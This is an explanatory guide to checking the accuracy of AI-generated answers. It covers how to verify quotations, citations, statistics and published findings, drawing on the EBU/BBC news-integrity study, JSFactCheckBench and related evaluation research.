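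Wanner and colleagues tested importance on 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each, then a copy with the most important claim removed and another with that claim made false. In one false copy, Geronimo belongs to the Sioux instead of the Apache. GPT-4o also split the answers and labelled each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" to the question, regardless of whether it was true. These are the shares of supported claims for questions with a single right answer:

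| Claims counted | Original answer | Key claim removed | Key claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |

Counting only the vital claims makes the false answer stand out. It helps much less with open-ended requests such as biographies, where precision on vital claims fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%. GPT-4o labelled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital, and it is hard to say which fact about a person's life matters most.

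Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging every answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. On single-answer questions, this caught 90% of the false copies but also flagged 45% of the original answers. Some of those originals surely contained real errors, but others may have been false alarms, which become more likely with each vital claim checked. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of true claims, an answer with four true vital claims has a 19% chance of being flagged. A second checker should therefore review any failed vital claim before anyone acts on the flag.

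People can label importance too. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) settled most labels by majority vote. Their annotators found that only a quarter of claims answer the question directly. Whoever assigns the labels should do so before seeing the verdicts, or they may be tempted to call an error unimportant because it is awkward.

For most evaluations, the best plan is probably to check every vital claim and a random sample of the rest, then weight the two groups by their size. Suppose an answer has 5 vital claims, of which 3 are right, and 15 others, of which the checker samples 5 and finds 4 right. At that rate, about 12 of the 15 would be right, so the estimate for the whole answer is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Pooling the ten checked claims would give 70%. Reporting precision on the vital claims separately is also useful because it avoids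 having to choose weights.

None of these plans detects a missing claim. In Wanner and colleagues' test, removing the most important claim left precision almost unchanged. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measure such gaps by calculating how many of the important facts an answer covers. To identify those facts, a model collects facts from relevant sources and rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. In a small evaluation, people can do this by hand. Before reading any answers, they write down the one or two claims that a good answer must contain, and then record whether each answer has them.

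## Checking quotations and citations

Quotations and citations are a good place to start checking because the answer usually names the speaker or links to the page. They also need checking more than most claims because readers trust them and models often get them wrong.

### Checking a quotation

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), includes Perplexity's answer to "Why did Birmingham bin men go on strike?" The answer contained three quotations, all with links to BBC articles.

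| Speaker named | Words in the answer | What the BBC found |
|---|---|---|
| The union Unite | "assault on wages and working conditions" | Not in the linked articles or anywhere else |
| Sharon Graham, who leads the union | "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" | The linked article has "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" |
| A city council spokesperson | "We have taken measures to support Birmingham City Council employees", and more | Not in the linked article or anywhere else |

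To check a quotation, the checker opens the linked page and searches it for a few distinctive words from the quotation. If they aren't there, searching for a number or a name may find the passage. Here, searching for "£8,000" finds what Graham said. If the page has nothing similar, the checker searches elsewhere, because the quotation may be genuine and only the link may be wrong.

The next step is to compare the words. Graham's quotation is *altered*, meaning she said something similar but not this. "Compensation" suggests money, while "mitigation" could include other kinds of help. The sentence would pass as a loose paraphrase without quotation marks, but readers will assume that quoted words are hers.

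The other two quotations look invented. No search can prove that nobody ever said something, so the strict verdict is "not enough information". It still seems fair to count them as errors, because a model should be able to give a source for any exact words it attributes to someone.

A news report is not always enough to verify a quotation, so it is better to check a recording or transcript. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. A checker who relied on one of those reports could easily have accepted the quotation as accurate.

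The checker also confirms who spoke. A *misattributed* quotation gives real words to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the cited article correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. A vague description of the speaker can mislead too. In an answer about Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of US vice president JD Vance.

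A quotation is *out of context* if the words are real but the answer gives them a meaning or status they did not have. To catch this, the checker reads the sentences around the quotation and notes its date and the kind of publication it comes from. The date matters because a remark made before an election, for instance, can look like a comment on the result. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were ordinary reporting.

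Gemini had altered that quotation as well. It gave the French as "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non", where Radio France's transcript has "c'était pas un coucou nazi". A checker working from an English version could miss the change of tense. If the quotation is a translation, the checker has to find the original and judge whether a competent translator could have chosen those words.

A list of everything in quotation marks will miss some copied sentences. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sorts the errors found in the study into types, includes an answer in which Perplexity did not distinguish copied words from paraphrase.

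### What text matching can settle

A program can check whether a quotation's exact words appear on a page faster than a person can, but it must first standardize quotation marks, dashes and line breaks. Exact matching would have rejected all three Birmingham quotations but accepted "balanced and fair", since those words were in the cited article. It doesn't verify the speaker, date or context. A person also needs to check failed matches, because a writer may have legitimately shortened the quotation with an ellipsis or added a word in brackets.

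Some developers use approximate matching instead, which is riskier. The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity to a source passage is at least 0.8, where similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. Perplexity quoted a long sentence from the European Parliament about Türkiye, but changed the ending from saying that EU membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" to saying that they "remain unmet". If the rest of the sentence was accurate, as the EBU's account implies, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.9, so the code would label the altered quotation "exact".

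The same code can also reject accurate quotations because it compares each one with the whole passage. Twenty words copied perfectly from a 200-word passage would score about 0.18, and the program would label them "inaccurate". Approximate matching is useful for finding the passage, but a person or a stricter program should then compare the words.

Even an accurate quotation may not support the claim next to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. For GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, quotations that matched the source text supported 62.4% of the claims by a strict standard and 99.5% by a lenient one. Another language model made these judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain. The strict figure was 77% for claims under 25 words and about 52% for longer ones, probably because a longer claim has more parts for the quotation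 to support.

### How often assistants misquote

In the EBU and BBC study, journalists rather than language models judged the answers. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches and were not meant to trick the assistants. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

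The study team hid the assistants' names from 271 journalists, who judged the 2,709 answers and another 353 to extra questions that some broadcasters had added. The Birmingham answer was one of these extras, which are excluded from the figures below. Each answer showed the date the assistant produced it, and the journalists judged the facts as of that date. They rated quotations, sourcing and several other qualities as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, meaning ones that could materially mislead a reader. Each broadcaster's project team then checked whether the evidence for every significant issue was clear and the label correct.

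Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained direct quotations. The table shows percentages of those answers, calculated from the EBU's published counts.

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant quotation problems | Any quotation problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 27% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 35% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 56% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 40% |

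The 12% may be too low. The second review covered only problems that a journalist had already called significant, so it could remove false alarms but could not find significant problems the journalists had missed. The journalists also marked 51 of the answers "don't know", 29 of them from Gemini.

On the other hand, the journalists had reasons to be strict. Broadcasters object to how AI companies use their work, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, was among the media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names helps prevent bias against any one of them, but not against all four. The ranking is therefore probably more reliable than the overall level, although some assistants may have been recognisable from their habits. Several broadcasters commented on how distinctive Gemini's sourcing was.

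An earlier BBC study found that "13% of the quotes sourced from BBC articles" were altered or missing from the article cited, as Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab. This figure is easy to confuse with the later study's 12%, but it is a share of quotations, while the 12% is a share of answers. If each quotation has a 13% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, an answer with three quotations has a 34% chance of containing at least one error. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't tell us whether assistants improved.

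The study used free versions of the assistants, which ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 round seems to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cites the 2025 results.

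### Checking a citation

For each citation, the checker checks whether the page exists, opens and supports the sentence. The checker then rereads the answer to find sentences that need a source but have none.

Invented pages are still common enough to look for. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated web addresses at 3% to 13%. In the EBU study, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor an official EU policy of that name existed. A dead link does not prove that a page was invented, because the owner may have moved or deleted it. Searching for the title and looking for an archived copy will often show whether the page existed.

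Academic references need more care, because a model can assemble a false one from parts of real ones. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that most responses contained at least one reference to a paper that was not in the index. Other references named real papers but got details wrong. The checker should check the title, authors, journal, year and identifier together, because a real title with the wrong authors can look correct if only the title is checked.

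Sometimes a cited page exists but the checker can't read it, usually because of a paywall. These citations should have their own label, because the checker can't tell whether the page supports the sentence. Citations to invented pages, by contrast, must stay in the total. If 10% of an assistant's citations are to invented pages and 85% of the rest support their sentences, 76.5% of all its citations are good. An evaluator who dropped the invented pages would report 85%.

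To judge support, the checker finds the relevant passage and compares it with the sentence, including any names, figures, dates and conditions. The checker should not rely on prior knowledge of the subject, so the instructions in *ragR* (2026) ban outside searches and outside knowledge, and tell annotators to judge only whether the supplied text supports the statement. In the EBU study, ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, and cited a Swiss article. The citation fails because the article said the EU was "reluctant to criticize Hungary", regardless of what the checker knows about the EU.

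The evaluator also has to specify how much of the source annotators should check. In *MedCite* (2025), annotators read only the abstracts of medical articles, so they would have marked a sentence as unsupported if it relied on a detail found only in the full text. This saves time, but the results then show only whether the abstract supports the sentence.

Current models do worst at citing pages that support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links. Every link from GPT-5.4 worked and 94% of the pages were on the right topic, but only 48% supported the sentence that cited them. Across the 11 proprietary models, support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Support also fell when the models searched more, dropping from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 as the limit on its searches and other tool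 calls rose from 2 to 150.

These figures are probably too pessimistic. A language model made the judgements, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of them by hand. Their program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it. If a model meant the citation to support only the last sentence, the others could count as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises an earlier benchmark in which a different set of systems scored much higher, at 78% to 94%. Evaluators who use either method should decide which sentences each citation covers before counting anything.

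People with the right training can agree well about whether a citation supports a claim. In *GANDR* (2026), two law-trained annotators used four labels for legal claims and their citations. They gave the same label 88.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. The medical annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study had an alpha of only 0.15, but comparing the two results overstates how much better the law-trained annotators did. The *GANDR* researchers had picked equal numbers of claims from each class that their software had assigned, so problems were not rare, and both annotators were working on the project.

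### Citation recall and precision

Evaluators usually summarise these checks with two measures from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). *Citation recall* is the share of sentences needing a source that are fully supported by their combined citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support the sentences they are attached to.

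A citation counts towards precision if it supports the whole sentence. A citation that supports only part of the sentence counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Citation precision is thus (*F* + *P*) / *N*, where *F* is the number of citations that give full support, *P* is the number of partial ones that meet this condition and *N* is the total number of citations.

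Here is an invented answer about cycling, with invented sources A to E. The first sentence adapts an example from Liu and colleagues.

| Sentence | What the sources cover | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol. | A: heart health only. B: cholesterol only. | Yes | A, B |
| It is easy on the joints. | C: the whole sentence. D: bicycle repair. | Yes | C |
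| Cyclists sleep better and live longer. | E: sleep only. | No | None |
| Most adults can start without training. | No source given | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Liu and colleagues combine recall and precision into a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here F1 is 55%.

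Reporting only one of the measures is risky because a model could raise its recall by attaching twenty links to every sentence, or its precision by citing one safe sentence and leaving the rest without a source. High precision also doesn't make an answer useful. Liu and colleagues found that precision was lower where people rated the answers as more helpful. They suspect that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but left in material barely related to the question.

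Recall depends on which sentences are counted as needing a source. Liu and colleagues include almost every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a language model first discards sentences that need no citation. If six of an answer's ten sentences have good sources and two others are unsourced common knowledge, recall is 60% under the stricter rule and 75% under the looser one. Claims that something does not exist are hard to handle under either rule because there may be no page to cite. *GANDR* mentions this as a case that future rules should cover.

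How an evaluator counts partial support also changes the figures. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), assessors trained by the US standards institute NIST mark each cited passage as giving full, partial or no support, and the scores are weighted by these labels. An evaluator who uses a weighted score should also publish the three counts, so that readers can compare the results with those of a study that accepts only full support.

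Liu and colleagues had 34 people check answers from four search engines in early 2023. Citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. Those products are now obsolete, and newer figures from human checkers are scarce. One exception is *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025), whose 13 annotators checked 983 claims and 1,146 citations and found a recall of 76.4% and a precision of 76.3%. The system wrote answers about humanitarian crises from a set of documents, so its scores may not apply to a chatbot that searches the open web.

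### When a supported sentence is false

A sentence can be false even if its citation passes all of these checks. In the EBU study, Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It cited a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC and reported the article accurately. But Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32.

Besides being out of date, a source can be wrong from the start, like the news reports of Trudeau's "stupid" trade war, or it can be satire. The next section covers which sources an evaluator should accept.

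A sentence can also match its source and still mislead by leaving something out. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, so a checker who only looks for the numbers will pass the sentence. But only 29 of the events had enough data for a conclusion. The sentence suggests that climate change intensified about one event in nine, when it intensified 25 of the 29 that researchers could assess, or 86%.

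The checker should therefore give two verdicts on each important sentence, one on whether the cited page supports it and one on whether it was true at the reference time. The EBU's journalists rated sourcing and factual accuracy separately. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 15% to 24% for the other assistants, largely because it often gave no links or named a broadcaster without linking to it. But it had the fewest answers with significant factual errors, at 14%, against 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT.

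## Checking published findings and statistics

Many claims come without a quotation or a link. When a model writes that a trial found an effect, or that 62% of schools have a garden, the checker has to find the evidence. Two careful people can reach different verdicts because they searched on different days, trusted different websites or gave up at different points. The evaluator can prevent much of this disagreement by deciding in advance what date to judge claims as of, which sources count, how to search, when to stop and what to write down.

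Niwa and colleagues explained all of these decisions in JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese dataset from October 2026. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models. A small model split the 170 answers into claims, and three people at a professional annotation company independently checked every claim. Removing duplicates and unreadable claims left 1,913. The models that wrote the answers date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are less relevant now than the checking method.

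### The reference time

Niwa and colleagues judged each claim as of the day they collected evidence for it, unless the claim named a time. Checkers could use only evidence available by then. The date matters because the answers to 39 of the 85 questions can change over time, 21 of them within a year.

When evaluating a model, it is usually fairer to check its answer against the facts on the day it answered than on the day of the check. Suppose a model gives the right tax rate on 1 March, the government changes the rate on 10 March, and the checker looks it up on 20 March. A checker who uses the new rate will mark a correct answer as false. A model with old training data is still wrong if it gives an outdated rate, because people who ask for the tax rate want the current one. But if the model writes "in 2024 the rate was 10%", the checker should check that claim against the 2024 rate.

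The correct answer can also depend on where the user is. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Evaluators can avoid arguments about where a rule applies by including the user's location in the question.

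Full Fact asked its questions daily to test consistency, which its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines as giving "materially the same answer to the same question over time" and across different wordings. An evaluator who asks each question once will miss errors that come and go. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in four, and the days are independent, one answer has a 25% chance of revealing the error and answers from five different days have a 76% chance. Wrong answers probably come in runs, though, so five answers spread over several weeks are more useful than five on consecutive days. A published correction doesn't reliably end a run. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it wrote about them.

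Asking new questions gives more information than repeating old ones, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks would give 1,540 answers per chatbot. With *m* answers per question and a correlation of *r* between them, *n* answers give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, the 1,540 answers give about as much information as 43 independent ones.

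### Which sources count

Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from 1,397 web domains, which they chose before searching. They relied on outside institutions to vet the domains. The table shows how many pages from each group the search found and how many the checkers used as evidence.

| Group | Who vets the sites | Pages found | Pages used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The domain registry, which issues addresses such as go.jp (government) and co.jp (companies) only to verified organisations | 7,931 | 539 |
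| Media | The Japanese newspaper association, with 73 listed organisations | 610 | 48 |
| Companies | The Tokyo Stock Exchange, with 1,029 companies | 294 | 8 |
| Wikipedia references | Wikipedia's editors, who had cited the site at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters or elections | 1,176 | 72 |

Unlike a list of banned sites, a list of allowed sites keeps out any site that nobody has considered. But it allows whole domains, including their weaker pages. About a quarter of the pages used have company addresses ending in co.jp, although some of these may belong to newspapers. One question in the dataset asks whether Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has recognised the effectiveness of a product called Cleverin. The maker's own website shouldn't settle that question. A sensible extra rule is to accept a company's page as evidence of what it sells or has announced, but not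 of whether its products work.

The list also leaves out two fact-checking sites, because Niwa and colleagues wanted to test automated fact-checkers and a published verdict would reveal the answer. Evaluators who only want to know whether a claim is true have no reason to exclude such sites, since a fact-check article is often the quickest route to the original documents.

Any source list needs testing. In a pilot with 219 answers, the checkers needed sources outside the core and media groups, which is why the other two groups exist. A team with a small budget could list kinds of source instead of domains, in order of preference: the original data or paper, the responsible public body, and news reports that name their source.

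### Searching, stopping and recording

For each claim in JSFactCheckBench, a small language model wrote one search query. Niwa and colleagues took the top 30 results and removed PDF files and pages outside the allowed domains. They then gave the checkers up to ten pages per claim, with an average of 9.4. The checkers read the pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide. They could not follow links to other pages or use pages behind a login or paywall.

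For each verdict based on a page, checkers recorded the page's address and the passage they relied on. If the passage was in a table, they copied the column or row header along with the value so the number would make sense on its own. For refuted claims, they also marked the fewest words that would have to change to make the claim true. This practice is worth copying because it shows the model's developer what was wrong and reveals when a checker has misread the claim.

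The search is the weakest part of this procedure. All three checkers saw the same pages, so if the query missed the right one, all of them missed it. They also stopped at the first sufficient page, so nobody read a page further down that contradicted it. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But those two people received the passages the original checkers had used, so the test shows that the passages were easy to read but not that another search would have found the same ones.

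Under one possible stopping rule, a human checker stops after finding the original source for exactly what the claim states. If there isn't one, the checker looks for two independent sources that agree, counting two newspapers that printed the same agency report as one. If the checker has found neither after ten pages or ten minutes, the verdict is "not enough information". Before accepting a vital claim, the checker also makes one search for the opposite, such as "school gardens no effect on diet".

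### Merging three checkers' verdicts

In JSFactCheckBench, a verdict of supported or refuted overrides "not enough information". If one checker finds a passage that supports or refutes a claim and the other two find nothing, the claim gets that checker's verdict. A majority vote applies only when some checkers chose supported and others chose refuted. These rules settled 98% of the claims, and two more people discussed the rest.

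Niwa and colleagues reason that a checker who gives one of these two verdicts has found evidence for it, while the other checkers have only failed to find any. That makes sense if most mistakes are oversights, but it is risky if checkers sometimes accept a passage that doesn't quite fit. The table compares the rule with a simple majority, using invented error rates and assuming that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated.

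| | One checker | Three checkers, one finding is enough | Three checkers, two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises a passage that settles the claim | 70% | 97% | 78% |
| Accepts a passage that does not settle it | 5% | 14% | 0.7% |

With the rule, checkers find many more real answers, but they also accept weak evidence nearly three times as often. An evaluator can keep most of the benefit by having a second person read any passage that only one checker relied on. Reading one passage takes much less time than repeating the search.

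A similar problem affects opinions. The label "unevaluable", for statements that nobody could verify, applies only if all three checkers choose it. If two checkers judge a statement to be an opinion and the third finds a page that seems to support it, the statement counts as a supported claim.

### What the labels cover

The final labels were 48.6% supported, 13.1% refuted, 29.2% not enough information and 9.1% unevaluable. It is hard to give a single figure for accuracy because so many claims were unsettled. Of the claims that Niwa and colleagues could settle, 79% were supported. Factual precision falls to 53% if claims labelled "not enough information" count as failures and unevaluable claims are excluded.

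"Not enough information" in this dataset means that about ten web pages did not settle the claim. An ordinary search probably could not settle some of these claims, such as the guidelines' example that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03. The evidence on others may have been in PDFs, which Niwa and colleagues excluded because reading documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much. Governments, courts, companies and journals publish many of their most detailed documents as PDFs, so the exclusion probably affects statistics and research findings more than other claims.

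The merging rule lowers the share of unsettled claims and the PDF rule raises it, but they affect different claims, so their effects may not cancel out. Niwa and colleagues don't report how many claims PDFs would have settled. An evaluator who needs to check statistics should allow PDFs and have checkers search them for the relevant number or term instead of reading them in full.

### Claims that something never happened

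Model outputs often contain denials of rumours, and it is hard to find sources for a denial. One claim in JSFactCheckBench is that no one had announced that Japan would abolish a gift tax exemption for 2024. The checkers found direct support for this claim in a page reporting a decision to keep the annual gift tax system.

Usually there is no such page. One example in the guidelines is the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If none of the candidate pages mentions such an announcement, the checkers mark the claim as supported, leave the link empty and add a comment. This is lenient, because after the same failed search they would mark most other claims "not enough information". Because of the PDF rule, they would also miss an announcement that an agency made only in a PDF, and would mark a false denial as supported.

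A failed search is stronger evidence against a claim when the search would probably have found support if the claim were true. Suppose a checker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an agency made an announcement. If the search would find a real announcement nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If the search would find it only half the time, the chance falls to 33%.

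Under a stricter rule, the checker accepts a claim that an event didn't happen only after searching a source where the event would almost certainly appear, such as the agency's full list of press releases. The checker records the source and the dates searched, and leaves other denials at "not enough information". Evaluators should also report accepted denials separately, because safe denials can inflate factual precision.

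### Sources that seem to conflict

Two sources may seem to disagree only because they describe different things. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, tested automated fact-checkers on AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. One claim was that US president Donald Trump had made vaccines voluntary, not mandatory. A system called DEFAME found an order encouraging vaccination and a rule requiring it for the armed forces, and labelled the evidence conflicting. But a government can require vaccination for soldiers while only encouraging it for everyone else.

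Chen and colleagues then gave the system instructions based on guidelines from the news agency AFP, and called the new version SkillCheck. It searched for who had authority over vaccination and found that state and local governments were mainly responsible. It marked the claim as refuted, matching the dataset's label.

Before calling sources conflicting, the checker should compare the group, place, date and definition each uses. If the sources still disagree, the checker should trust the original data over reports about them, and a published correction over the version it replaces. If neither rule applies, the checker records both passages. AVeriTeC has a separate label for conflicting evidence. In a scheme with only three verdicts, marking the claim "not enough information" and adding a note is safer than having checkers vote, because a majority can't show which source is right.

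### Research findings and expert judgement

To verify a research finding, the checker finds the paper and compares the claim with what the researchers measured, whom they studied, what they compared and how sure they were. In the invented school garden trial, a checker who stopped at "positive results" would miss that the pupils ate no more vegetables. The checker also looks for any retraction or correction issued before the reference time. If the claim is general, such as "school gardens improve children's diets", a systematic review is better evidence than one trial.

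Errors in claims about published findings can be small. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 errors in models' answers about guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Twenty-five were wrong numerical thresholds, and 14 concerned the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six were invented attributions. A treatment that doctors "may consider" is different from one they "should" give, so checkers need to compare those words as carefully as the numbers.

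The same study shows why the evaluator must name the exact document. Of 606 flagged instances, 284 were real errors and 235 were mistakes in the verification. Another 50 were "cross-source deviations" and 37 were "version mismatches". For these last two groups, 14% of the total, the right verdict seems to depend on which guideline or edition the evaluator uses.

An expert may disagree with the published text, perhaps because a new trial has made a guideline out of date. What to check then depends on how the claim is worded. "The guidelines recommend drug A" is true if the edition in force at the reference time recommends it, whatever the expert thinks. "Drug A is the best treatment" is a claim about medicine, and the expert may know of evidence against it. The checker should ask for that evidence and record it, because other people can't check an expert's opinion, and medical experts often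 disagree. If the expert can't point to anything published, the checker should base the verdict on the text and note the objection.

### A checklist for statistics

People notice more errors when they know what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged answers to scholarly questions. Only one mentioned invented citation details unprompted, but eight did when they had a list of possible errors. The experts may also have raised some false alarms, but the difference is large enough to make a checklist worth using.

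For a statistic, the checker can work through eight points. The examples are invented.

| Point | Question | How a claim goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | What figure did the people who collected the data publish? | A news article misprints 14% as 41%, and the model repeats it. |
| Quantity | What did they measure? | Crimes reported to the police become all crimes. |
| Population | Whom or what does the figure cover? | A survey of one region becomes a national figure. |
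| Unit | Is it in thousands, euros, kilometres? | A column in thousands becomes millions. |
| Period | Which dates does it cover? | A figure for one month becomes a figure for the year. |
| Denominator | A share of what? | 60% of those who replied becomes 60% of those invited. |
| Rounding | Does the source figure round to the claimed one? | 4.46 becomes 4.5, and then 5. |
| Comparison or calculation | Does the result follow from the source figures? | A rise from 10% to 12% becomes "a 2% rise" instead of 2 points, or 20%. |

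*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models diagnose computer failures, has its annotators recompute any figure that a model derives from others. In one example, a model reports a 200% increase in errors when the correct figure is 20%. Searching the logs for "200%" would not help, because the model calculated that figure itself.

### The case of 52% and 53.52%

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which DEFAME and SkillCheck reached different verdicts because only SkillCheck required a figure for the year in question. The claim, which refers to 2020, was that 52% of Nigeria's current population lived in urban areas. DEFAME found estimates of 53% to 54%, including 53.52% for 2022, treated these as close enough and marked the claim as supported. SkillCheck found a speech of 1 October 2020 in which President Muhammadu Buhari gave 52%, but no data to support it, so its verdict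 was "not enough information". The dataset's label is "supported", so Chen and colleagues count SkillCheck's verdict as an error, although they call it reasonable given the evidence it had.

The 2022 figure does not support the claim, because it is for a different year and rounds to 54%. It is consistent with 52% in 2020 only if the urban share rose by about 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points a year in between. That may well have happened, but the checker would be guessing, and an equally lenient checker could accept 55%. The speech matches the claim's number and date, but a politician repeating a figure is not its source, and the claim may even have come from the speech.

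A human checker should open the series that contains the 53.52% figure and read the value for 2020. If that value is between 51.5% and 52.5%, the claim is supported. If the series has since been revised, the simplest rule is to use the version available at the reference time and note whether the revision would change the verdict. If there is no 2020 figure, SkillCheck's verdict is correct, even though it disagrees with the dataset.

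### How close a number has to be

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, count a source figure *u* as matching a claimed figure *v* if they differ by at most ½ × 10^(−*d*), where *d* is the number of decimal places in the claim. A claim of 0.8749 matches 0.87487 in the source, and a claim of 52% matches anything from 51.5% to 52.5%. For numbers such as "3 million", the checker can apply the same idea to the last digit the writer seems to have meant, so a source figure of 2.8 million would match.

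This is a good default because it holds more precise claims to a stricter standard. But it can be too strict or too lenient, as these invented cases show.

| Claim | Source | Result of the rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rose from 4% to 5%. | 4.4% and 4.6% | Both figures pass | The rise was 0.2 points, not 1. |
| The party won 5% of the vote, enough to enter parliament. | 4.97%, with a threshold of 5% | 5% passes | The party missed the threshold. |
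| About 50% of members voted. | 48.7% | Fails if read to the nearest 1% | Most readers would accept "about 50%". |
| 53% of people live in towns. | 53.52% | Fails | The writer cut off the decimals, a harmless slip. |

Four additions cover most of these cases:

- The tolerance applies only when the quantity, population and period already match.
- The checker recalculates changes and comparisons from the source's unrounded figures.
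- Thresholds, doses, dates and legal limits must match exactly, including the difference between "above 50" and "50 or above".
- After words such as "about" or "nearly", the checker allows a difference of up to 5% of the source figure, unless the claim depends on a smaller difference.

The 5% limit is arbitrary, and another evaluator might reasonably choose 3% or 10%. Choosing the limit before seeing the answers matters more than its exact value. A small miss like the one in the last row can still be marked "refuted", with a note that the error is minor. The size of the penalty is then decided during scoring.

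### Real numbers in the wrong place

The rule doesn't check whether a matching number describes the right thing, and human studies suggest that models often get this wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numerical claims from 18 research papers written by AI agents. Annotators could search the agents' files for the result behind each number. About four in five unsupported numbers were in the files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only whether the number appeared somewhere would have passed 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures.

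In one paper, an agent gave 0.1000 as the result of an experiment. The value appeared 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a setting that the agent had chosen before the run. A checker who searches a long report for "52%" can also find an unrelated match. If the report contains 100 whole-number percentages, each equally likely to be any value from 1% to 100%, there is a 63% chance that at least one is 52%, so a match is weak evidence until the checker has read the row and column headings.

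Two annotators labelled 48 of the claims and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.89. However, the second annotator was a co-author, and both started from three possible sources that a program had selected, although they could open other files. The results also come from research papers on a single benchmark, so the four-in-five figure may not hold for chatbots.

*MM-ReportBench* (2026) examined 200 reports that models had written from tables and found invented or wrong numbers in 38.5% of them. In another 14%, the main problem was confusion between tables, such as mixing up items from a balance sheet and an income statement.

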